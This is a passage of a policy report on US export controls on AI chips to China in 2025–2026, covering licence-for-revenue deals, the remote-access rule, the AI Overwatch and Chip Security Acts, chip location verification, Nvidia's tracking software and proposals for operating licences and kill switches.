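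Supporters argued that quotas would limit how many chips smugglers could move through any one country and would keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and among its allies. The American AI company Anthropic endorsed the rule and asked for a lower ceiling on orders outside the quota. Both sides had commercial interests, since Nvidia wanted to sell more chips and Anthropic competes with AI developers who would have found chips harder to buy.

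The disagreement was never settled, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes protests from industry and allied governments before the announcement and uncertainty afterwards about which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026, in a document that also imposed licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Supporters had been right to worry about third countries, though this does not show that a quota would have stopped the smuggling.

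### Licences in exchange for money

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, which stopped the sales. Nvidia said in July that it expected to resume them. In August the White House announced that Nvidia and AMD, the second-largest American designer of AI chips, could sell certain chips in China if they gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue, the Los Angeles Times reported. The earlier disputes over fast computers and encryption had involved no such terms.

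A payment does not reduce a chip's military value, and it gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that it restricts for security reasons. The deal divided members of Congress, most of whom favoured controls on selling AI technology to China.

In December, Huang argued against making slower chips for China at all, telling reporters, "We can't degrade the chips that we sell to China. They won't accept that." Chinese customers had already accepted three degraded models, but by then Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H20, and Huang wanted permission to sell a better chip.

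He got it within days. President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would receive 25 per cent. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, so its TPP is more than three times the 2023 threshold. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS published in January 2026:

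- Chinese orders could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the vendor shipped to customers in the United States.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening requirements.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

The government collected its 25 per cent as a tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why officials taxed the chips as imports. The policy also covered AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

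### The GAIN AI Act

Nvidia was also fighting the GAIN AI Act, the proposal to give American buyers priority. Huang told reporters that it would be "detrimental" to the United States. The proposal had support in both parties, but negotiators left it out of the defence bill in December 2025.

The only figure for what this cost Nvidia is $5 million, which Senator Banks raised at the Senate hearing a year later. Huang had already said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. According to Eastland, when Huang was challenged about opposing a bill with that aim, he said he did not recall his earlier comment and did not know the details of the bill.

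The January 2026 conditions on the H200 also aimed to protect American customers' supply. Nvidia could accept these conditions in exchange for a licence. A statute posed a greater risk to the company because only Congress could later relax it.

### Why the H200 sales ended

Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026 show that BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May. Tencent had permission to buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. The vendors had shipped none of the approved chips by 11 May, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

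The main obstacle was the Chinese government. In August Nvidia told American financial regulators that China had restricted purchases of some H200 products. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Divided among the chips in Hong Kong, that would be only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200, so the figure cannot include most of them.

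In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower chip-to-chip connections to comply with the rules. After the government tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover those chips too, Nvidia developed the less powerful H20 for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations. In July 2025 Nvidia said it was applying to resume H20 sales and that the government had assured it licences would be granted.

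Nvidia's decision may have been a response to either the American or the Chinese government. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought Nvidia was trying to reassure American regulators. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Either way, Nvidia gave up little, because the $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of its revenue for the quarter and the company had no assurance that Beijing would let in more chips.

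Mathur (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia had also asked to sell chips from its newer Blackwell generation to China, and that the administration had refused. Nvidia's lobbying had won it permission to sell China the H200, a chip two generations behind the best it was selling elsewhere.

### Renting chips outside China

For years, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could legally rent time on one in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS had advised that a data centre selling computing power was not exporting anything to its customer, because the chips stayed where they were. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains how BIS changed its position in November 2026. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed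 BIS to act, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement within the government.

Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, a vendor needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit works as a compute cap on rented chips, and several provisions make it harder to avoid:

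- A company cannot split the work between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share computing tasks or data.
- The limit applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, its owner needs permission.
- The vendor has to find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre will not provide the information, BIS presumes that the vendor knows of a prohibited use.
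- Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos. In the five countries where licences are newly required, buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that they must report monthly.

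The duty to investigate customers resembles the 1995 computer rules, under which Silicon Graphics sold machines to a Russian weapons laboratory without applying for a licence. The new rule is stricter in that a chip vendor cannot use a data centre's failure to answer as an excuse, whereas Silicon Graphics could say that its customer had misled it. Vendors still have to rely on what data centres tell them, and a dishonest data centre could supply false records.

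Nvidia had been one of the strongest opponents of such limits in Washington, The Korea Times reported, citing The Information. In July 2026 the company said that a bill giving the Commerce Department power over rented computing could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard. After the rule came out, the investment bank Jefferies estimated that it could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year, or 10 to 14 per cent of the company's data-centre business at the latest quarter's rate. But Kress told investors that the rule would not affect total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips.

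Kress had good reason to calm investors because their company had just lost its chief executive, but a long queue of buyers would make the claim plausible. Such a queue would also weaken Nvidia's case against the rule. If other buyers take every chip that Chinese companies cannot rent, the rule costs Nvidia little while the shortage lasts.

The rule may be open to challenge in court. BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed a new law. A data-centre company could cite that support as evidence that BIS lacked the power to act alone, although the limits on judicial review of export controls would make a lawsuit difficult.

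### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would take some decisions about chip exports away from the Commerce Department. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for an early version in January 2026, soon after the administration agreed to the H200 sales. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* describes two thresholds. A vendor would need a licence above the lower one and could not sell to countries of concern above the higher one. Congress could also block a licence by passing a joint resolution. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, compared this to the rules for selling weapons abroad.

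David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post saying that it would handicap the President in dealing with China. Representative Darrell Issa objected that Congress "is not a good regulator" and wanted it to review applications at the start of the process, so that a late decision would not delay production. Even with the power to block licences, Congress could rarely have stopped a sale that the President wanted, because a joint resolution needs the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

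The bill gained support after the revelations about Huang in November. A White House adviser had attacked the early version, but the White House later contributed clauses on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. By 3 December, all the committee chairmen who had to consent had agreed to include the bill in the final defence bill.

Accounts of the ban differ because the bill's text kept changing. At the January vote, the committee's senior Democrat said the bill would stop sales of Blackwell chips for at least two years. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues wrote that the updated bill would ban the most advanced chips permanently. Eastland gave the most recent account on 4 December, reporting a ban of at least 18 months on chips of Blackwell's standard. By then, negotiators had not released the final text, and the House, the Senate and the President still had to approve it.

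Nvidia would lose few immediate sales under the ban, because the administration already refuses licences for Blackwell chips and the company expects no revenue from Chinese data centres. But the ban would stop Nvidia from gaining sales later by persuading the President to allow them, as it had with the H20 and H200. On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia signalled that it was open to supporting limits on sales to US adversaries. Reuters called this a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter controls. Nvidia gave up little by making it, since it had stopped selling the H200 in China two weeks earlier.

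### AMD and the toolmakers

AMD benefited from Nvidia's lobbying without taking a prominent part in the dispute. The 15 per cent deal covered its chips, the H200 policy included its MI325X, and the 880,000 approved chips included some of its products. Nvidia's Huang met the President and faced the Senate. AMD may have lobbied in private, but it had little reason to draw attention to itself when Nvidia was seeking terms that would apply to both.

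The companies that make chip-manufacturing equipment depend much more on China than Nvidia does. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon, expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, roughly ten times the share that H200s and similar chips brought Nvidia in its last quarter of sales. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron also answer to their own governments. The Match Act, which Congress was considering alongside the AI Overwatch Act, would have American officials negotiate with those governments before imposing controls on foreign companies directly.

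The toolmakers' concession on servicing machines in China was smaller than Nvidia's H200 licence but more useful. Chip factories need regular maintenance, so a full ban could have ended the toolmakers' service business there and disrupted machines China had already bought.

Nvidia and the toolmakers also have opposing interests over limits on advanced manufacturing equipment. Chinese chip designers such as Huawei need this equipment to compete with Nvidia, so the limits hurt ASML but protect Nvidia from the rivals Huang says he is worried about.

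### Do the limits strengthen Chinese rivals?

Huang mainly argues that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese chip makers. He says buyers who cannot get Nvidia's products buy from Huawei, which uses the money to improve its chips and eventually competes with Nvidia around the world. If China could buy American chips, he says, it would remain dependent on American technology. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* notes that he put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, so Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in his argument.

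There is some evidence for the first part. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. In 2023, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that Chinese products would fill the gap, and BIS replied that it shared concerns about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. India provided an older example of the same effect when it responded to the delayed Cray sale in the early 1990s by building and marketing its own supercomputer.

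China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. In 2004 it was already taxing imported chips more heavily than domestic ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that China will build up its own chip industry whatever the United States does, and that selling it chips in the meantime gives it "a big boost". Amodei has an interest in the limits, since Chinese AI companies with fewer chips are weaker competitors for Anthropic.

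Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the best available test of the second part of Huang's argument, that sales would keep China dependent. When Washington offered the chips, China let in only a small share and encouraged its companies to use domestic processors. It left 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which it would not have done if it wanted to keep relying on Nvidia. Huang could reply that Beijing stopped trusting American suppliers because of three years of American restrictions, and would have bought freely without them. That is possible, but it would not make sales an effective way to restore dependence now.

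The effect of the limits also depends on how quickly Chinese companies can replace the chips they cannot buy. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would be able to make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. BIS later approved the sale of more than four times as many American chips to China within a few months. The comparison is rough because the chips differ in speed and Huawei's output has probably grown since. Still, it suggests that, at least in the short term, American sales could have added much more computing power in China than Huawei could supply if those sales were blocked. Chip limits may still bring Huawei more customers and money, but the company also needs manufacturing equipment, which the United States and its allies restrict separately.

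## Proposals to verify where AI chips are, 2025–2026

Export limits on AI chips work only if the chips stay with the buyers named on the licences, and many do not. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required vendors to verify where their exported AI chips were. Trade associations called the technology untested. By March 2026 the bill's sponsors had loosened it so much that a vendor might be able to comply through inspections and inventories alone. Nvidia built its own tracking software, which it offered to customers as optional in December 2025 and made compulsory for some foreign customers in November 2026. On 4 December the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence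 bill.

### How signal timing limits where a chip can be

The method with the most support among the bill's backers is signal timing, also called ping-based or delay-based location verification. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond). A check has four steps:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
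2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and notes how long the reply took.
4. The server multiplies the time by the speed of light and halves the result, because the signal had to go there and back. The chip cannot be farther away than that.

Suppose a vendor has a licence to send a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the same city gets a reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. It is therefore not in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 1,900 kilometres away. Real signals are slower, since they travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light and switches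 delay them further. A chip in Hainan would need at least 19 milliseconds to reply through fibre.

A fast reply can show that a chip is close to a server, but a slow one can't show that it is far away, because the network may be busy. An artificial delay would make a chip look farther from Kuala Lumpur, when a smuggler wants it to look close. A proxy computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer quickly, but it couldn't sign the random number without the chip's key. These limits weaken one of the main objections to signal timing, which CSIS attributes to critics, that smugglers could fool the system with proxies or artificial delays. The objection has more force if officials use delays from several servers to estimate a chip's position, because a smuggler could then shift the estimate.

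The key is the more serious weakness. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. An ordinary computer in Malaysia could then impersonate a chip in Shenzhen. A government laboratory might have the skill to extract a key, though smuggling rings may not. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, their method recognised up to 100 per cent of the chips it had seen before.

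The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, puts the median accuracy of signal timing at about 60 miles and says this is enough to identify the right country almost every time. That is plausibly enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and that attackers can fake them.

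### Software reports, attestation and inspection

Signal timing is one of several ways to check on a chip, and each fails under different conditions:

| Method | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signal timing | A server times the chip's signed reply | The chip needs a network connection and a key nobody has copied |
| Software report | A program on the customer's computers reports which chips are there and where | The customer may remove or alter the program |
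| Attestation | The chip proves its identity, and often the state of its software, with a secret key | It does not show where the chip is |
| Neighbour check | Chips confirm that the machines installed beside them are still there | A smuggler can move the whole group |
| Remote video | An auditor directs someone through the site on camera | The customer can stage the scene or fake the pictures |
| Physical inspection | Someone visits and counts the chips | Visits are slow, and the customer may prepare for them |

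Software location reports have the same problem as the Pentium III serial number, which websites could read only through software on the customer's own computer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the bill, says attackers can easily fake both the location a device reports and the location inferred from its network connections. Attestation solves part of this problem by proving which chip is responding, and signal timing provides an estimate of how far away it is.

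Inspection is less dependable than it sounds. Earlier in 2026, American prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the alleged scheme used dummy servers, and the real ones moved on after inspections. Requiring each machine to attest to its identity would have exposed an empty shell, so inspection and attestation work better together.

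IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that signal timing, unlike inspection, reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip in a crate can't respond. IAPS, a think tank that has done much of the work on these checks, suggests using signal timing routinely and sending someone, or asking for video, when a result looks odd. Odd results would be common, since CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and a chip that doesn't respond may just be switched off.

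Location checks don't show who is using a chip. The user of a processor in Singapore could be an American university or a Chinese military supplier that rents it. BIS had to address rentals in a separate rule in November 2026.

### What the checks would cost

In September 2026 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, an assessment of location checks as a way to enforce export controls. *Tracking AI Chips* found that signal timing was the cheapest option, according to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review. The Review also considered this method the hardest to evade. If both are right, choosing the cheapest option would not mean giving up reliability, at least for chips connected to a network.

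IAPS's 2024 study *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSIS estimated server costs of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 landmark servers at $25,000 each. At that price, $1 million would pay for 13 servers for three years, so the two estimates must assume very different networks. The higher CSIS figure is about 0.5% of what Nvidia earned from licensed chip sales to China in one quarter of 2026.

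Inspectors, by contrast, have to travel to every site, so inspections cost more as the number of sites grows. By 2002, the Commerce Department had a long backlog of required visits to exported computers.

These figures leave out most staffing costs. CSIS lists audits, special export procedures and incident response plans among the continuing costs. Staff would also have to investigate each chip that stopped responding.

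### How the Chip Security Act changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties introduced it in the House on May 15. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The department would then study stronger mechanisms, possibly including ways to slow down a chip, and could later require vendors to adopt them.

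A House draft of 15 July 2025 made large changes. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), shows the old wording and the new together:

- It doubled the first deadline to a year.
- It let Commerce accept alternatives to signal timing. One was periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site. Another was certification by an American-headquartered company that it still controlled the chips and could account for them.
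- It said that nothing in the act directed Commerce to require location hardware, a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts a chip to a set area.
- It limited the requirements to products marketed for AI data centres, and exempted factories that make chips designed by other companies.
- It let Commerce waive the requirements in some circumstances if foreign chips were undermining the act's goals.

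The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The July draft says only that Congress is not directing Commerce to require one, which does not forbid Commerce from doing so under its other powers.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version on 26 March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares it with the original:

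| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable |
| Rules on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
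| If the study finds suitable ones | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

Vendors would have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, but would first get a reasonable time to check or repair it. This partly addresses the problem of chips that are merely switched off. The requirement covers chips exported or transferred after it takes effect, so it appears to leave out those already in foreign data centres.

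A House panel passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea, relaying Bloomberg, described the committee's approach as light regulation that did not force vendors to adopt location-tracking technology or a remote shut-off, and that counted existing security practices as acceptable mechanisms. The bill's supporters made it sound tougher, with a House committee on China saying that it would require location verification mechanisms, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

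The two descriptions are compatible if an employee counting servers is a form of location verification. Much would depend on which mechanisms Commerce accepted. ASF and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, wrote in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* in February 2026 that physical inspection would be an option but that technical location verification would probably be the main method.

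Rehman, a campaigner for pausing AI development who has no legal training, thinks the committee conceded too much. "Periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, so a customer could move incriminating equipment before the auditor arrived. Commerce might also take four years to require the stronger mechanisms, two for the study and two more to act on it. The text supports both criticisms, though Commerce could act before these deadlines.

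### Whether industry pressure softened the bill

Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from SIA, lengthened the deadlines. The changes suited vendors. The July draft removed any requirement for new hardware, which takes years to design. Vendors said that some data centres had no internet connection, and the draft also let those sites use audits.

There is some direct evidence that the sponsors considered vendors' concerns. ZDNet Korea says the committee chose its light approach because of the burden on companies. CSIS describes the sponsors as stressing the bill's narrow scope amid growing industry concern.

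The best-known lobbying document came too late to explain the main changes. Seven trade associations sent it to the committee's leaders on 21 July 2025, six days after the date on the draft. The same groups probably made their case privately before then, but no public record connects a particular change to a particular company or association.

SIA publicly opposed the bill by name on 3 March 2026, three weeks before the vote, which also suggests that it had not got what it wanted.

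A criminal case probably explains why the committee acted when it did. A week before the vote, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case gave the bill new urgency. The day after the charges became public, Cotton and the bill's lead House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, wrote to the commerce secretary and asked him to start on some of the bill's provisions without waiting for Congress, though they admitted that "no tool is foolproof" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026).

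### The trade associations' objections

The signatories of the July 2025 letter included SIA and CTIA, the wireless association that had fought the phone kill switch. They said that they opposed smuggling and wanted Congress to give enforcement agencies more money. A legal requirement for new technology should be a last resort, in their view, and NIST should test the methods first. They had five main objections:

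- Nobody had tried location checks on tens of millions of chips around the world, or against determined attackers. A demonstration under controlled conditions could not show that they would work.
- Security features added in a hurry could slow the chips down and create openings for hackers.
- Many data centres have an unreliable internet connection or none. Some are "air-gapped", meaning that their operators deliberately keep them off outside networks.
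- Chinese companies could use American chips remotely, whatever the location.
- Buyers around the world would trust American technology less.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the first objection a catch-22, because the associations opposed using the system and then cited its lack of use as evidence against it. The Fund has a point, but vendors could have run a large trial as a step between a laboratory demonstration and a worldwide legal requirement. The associations' objection was stronger in July 2025, when supporters could point mainly to prototypes on Nvidia's H100, than in late 2026, when Nvidia said its tracking tool covered more than 100,000 processors.

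The bill lets Commerce accept audits and certifications at air-gapped sites, so supporters have a good answer to the objection that these sites could not comply. But the most isolated data centres would then be checked by the methods that are easiest to fake. The objection about remote use is true, but it is mainly a reason to regulate rentals too.

The security objection is harder to settle. Software that reports to an outside server gives attackers another target, and R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) is mainly about this risk. The bill's supporters reply that signal timing could use the attestation channels already in Nvidia's chips and would not reveal the customer's data or what the chip was computing.

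An incident in October 2026 supports both sides' arguments. Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which the US does not allow into China, on the network of the state-owned company China Telecom. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Lava identified them through one of Nvidia's own monitoring tools. Data centres install the tool to watch the health of their servers, but outsiders can often reach it, sometimes without a password. Monitoring software can therefore expose smuggled chips, but it can also let strangers see what is inside a data centre. A government-approved check might be better protected, but it would also run on many more machines. Lava also could not determine where the chips physically were, which signal timing is meant to do.

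### Would foreign buyers object?

The associations' last objection, about trust, became the industry's main one. In its March 2026 statement, the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that rushing unproven features into law would undermine efforts to export American AI technology. In September 2025, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI 2025), which had opposed China's compulsory Wi-Fi standard in 2004, feared that buyers would have to choose between faster American chips and a "tracking-free Chinese option". It asked Congress to support a study, as the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had proposed. Huizenga says his bill supports the same plan.

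CSIS draws an analogy with the American F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly out of concern that Washington could control it through its software. Fighters are a poor match for data-centre chips, though, because a country's defence depends on them and the concern was about control, whereas a location check only shows where a chip is. China's questioning of Nvidia over the H20 chip is a closer comparison, but Beijing had its own reasons to discourage purchases.

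In June 2026 six companies that track sensitive shipments predicted the opposite, telling congressional leaders that stronger verification would reassure chip customers and make American vendors more competitive, NBC News reported. They argue that governments allow more exports when they can see where the goods went. The July 2025 draft did direct Commerce to consider easier export terms for chips with approved mechanisms, but it did not guarantee those terms.

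Neither side has produced much evidence from buyers. Chinese chip makers could not meet world demand in 2026, and Nvidia had more orders than it could fill, so few customers could have switched suppliers because of a location check, even if they disliked it. Customers could still leave later, as the industry predicted, when they have more choice.

Opponents also compare the bill with the Clipper chip. The Action Fund replies that a location check, unlike Clipper, reads no communications and can use a published design. It is right about the technology. But foreign customers who distrust the American agencies behind Clipper could also distrust a location check, even though they would risk less by accepting one than by accepting Clipper.

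DQIndia's March 2026 opinion piece *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepted that companies might have sound commercial reasons to verify chip locations, but objected to the impression of control that a government mandate would create. Nvidia's own conduct soon made this distinction between commercial and mandated tracking hard to maintain.

### Nvidia's tracking software

In 2024 Nvidia said that it "cannot track products after they are sold", according to HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*. The statement was about second-hand Jetson products, which are small computers for robots and similar devices, and may not have been meant to cover data-centre chips. In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology for tracking was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already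 contained much of it. Independent experts whom Reuters consulted agreed.

Foster says Nvidia's staff privately agreed, but the company has not confirmed this. He did not ask them why Nvidia wasn't already tracking its chips voluntarily. Nvidia's later products make his account more believable but can't prove it.

The first of these products appeared in December 2025. Nvidia's software, now called Fleet Intelligence, collects the location, temperature, power use and workload of chips in a customer's data centres and displays them on a website. According to Tom's Hardware, it estimates location partly from network delays, the principle behind signal timing. The customer installs the program and can inspect its code. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot disable or alter a chip, and that it was unlikely to stop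 smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

Nvidia told Reuters that the software could identify the country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smugglers. In October 2026 the company called diversion "a drop in the bucket" and said that recent court cases had involved less than half of one per cent of controlled products. That figure is a minimum, because court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have found and prosecutors have charged. The estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is less certain, but it is meant to include smuggling that never reached court.

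A few weeks later Nvidia began to require the software. In early November, Bloomberg reported that computing companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Nvidia had also reportedly removed half the Asian companies from its list of approved buyers. CBS News reported that on 30 November Nvidia announced a wider requirement for cloud companies abroad and said it would also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

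This is much stronger than the December 2025 measure. A customer who removes the program now risks losing access to Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has reason to ask questions when a chip disappears from the reports. A dishonest customer might still falsify the reports unless Nvidia ties each one to the chip's own key.

The coverage is also small so far. Nvidia says it has tens of millions of processors in service in approved countries. If so, Fleet Intelligence covered at most about one per cent of them at the time of the announcement, or roughly 100,000. The new rule will raise that number, but it applies only to "some" providers, which Nvidia chooses.

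### Megaspeed and the defence bill

Nvidia made the November announcement under heavy political pressure. One of its customers, Megaspeed International of Singapore, is under investigation in the United States and Singapore over suspected chip smuggling. A September report by C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. Tom's Hardware identifies that company as Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said in late October or early November that his dealings with Megaspeed were "completely normal" and that Nvidia had counted every chip it had supplied.

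Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. American intelligence had reportedly identified a woman with whom he had an affair as a Chinese spy, a claim Beijing called unfounded. He returned to his job after 11 days, but still faced hearings in Congress. Foster said the scandal had increased his colleagues' support for the Chip Security Act.

On 17 June, a coalition asked Congress to add the Chip Security Act and other chip measures to the defence bill, in FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026). The Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill in July, by 50 votes to 46, but the dispute was about military action against Iran and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By early November, the Senate's text included the Chip Security Act. R Street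 complained that putting the act in the defence bill was preventing a proper debate, much as SIA had complained about the GAIN AI Act a year before.

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about what he knew of smuggling, and said every chip leaving the country should carry a tag showing where it went. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had cleared the bill for the final defence package shortly before the hearing. Eastland reported the next day that the three chip bills had changed little. She said the Chip Security Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

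On 4 December the package was still awaiting its final votes. If the bill becomes law in December and keeps the deadlines set in March 2026, vendors will need their first mechanisms by December 2027.

Nvidia could try to meet the requirement with Fleet Intelligence and its site visits, since the committee's version recognised existing practices. The November announcement may therefore be early compliance as much as an attempt to prevent the law. The wireless industry made a similar move in 2014, when it promised to offer phone locks a month before Minnesota passed a law requiring them. But the chip law would also bind AMD and other vendors, and Nvidia could no longer decide which customers to check.

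Neither the bill nor Fleet Intelligence would let anyone switch off a chip that was found in China, so Foster plans to propose operating licences next year.

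## Proposals for remote shut-off, operating licences and compute caps

The Chip Security Act would not stop a diverted chip from working, but since 2024 researchers have designed chips that would stop, mostly by requiring a current operating licence to run. Other designs would limit how many chips a customer can link together, or how much computing can go into one AI model. No government appears to require such controls yet, and no vendor appears to sell an AI chip that has them. Nvidia rejected kill switches in August 2025, a week after Chinese officials questioned it about alleged ones in its H20 chip. Its arguments are strong against a secret off switch and weaker against a licence that outsiders can inspect, but the people proposing licences have not settled who should hold the keys.

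### What vendors would have to build

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips* that every high-performance data-centre AI chip carry a hardened "security module". The module would block the chip unless its firmware (its built-in software) was up to date and, where the rules required a licence, that licence was current. CNAS compared this to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, worked on a similar scheme called "offline licensing".

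CNAS presented the licence partly as a benefit to vendors. It argued that export controls have to be broad to work, and that broad controls cost American companies sales. If the government could cut off one misbehaving customer, it might not need to block sales to a whole country. CNAS therefore wanted the Commerce Department to make promises about future export markets to vendors that built the security features. One possible promise was easier licensing for lower-risk customers in China.

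Later proposals vary in what triggers the restriction and how severe it is:

| Proposal | What the vendor would build | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up licence | A check that keeps an unlicensed chip from starting | None, if the licence is valid |
| Expiring licence | A meter, and a secure record of used licences | The chip stops or slows unless someone renews the licence |
| Location condition | A chip that works only while it can prove where it is | A chip that cannot prove its location stops |
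| Throttle | A circuit that slows AI work when needed | AI work slows, and the system keeps running |
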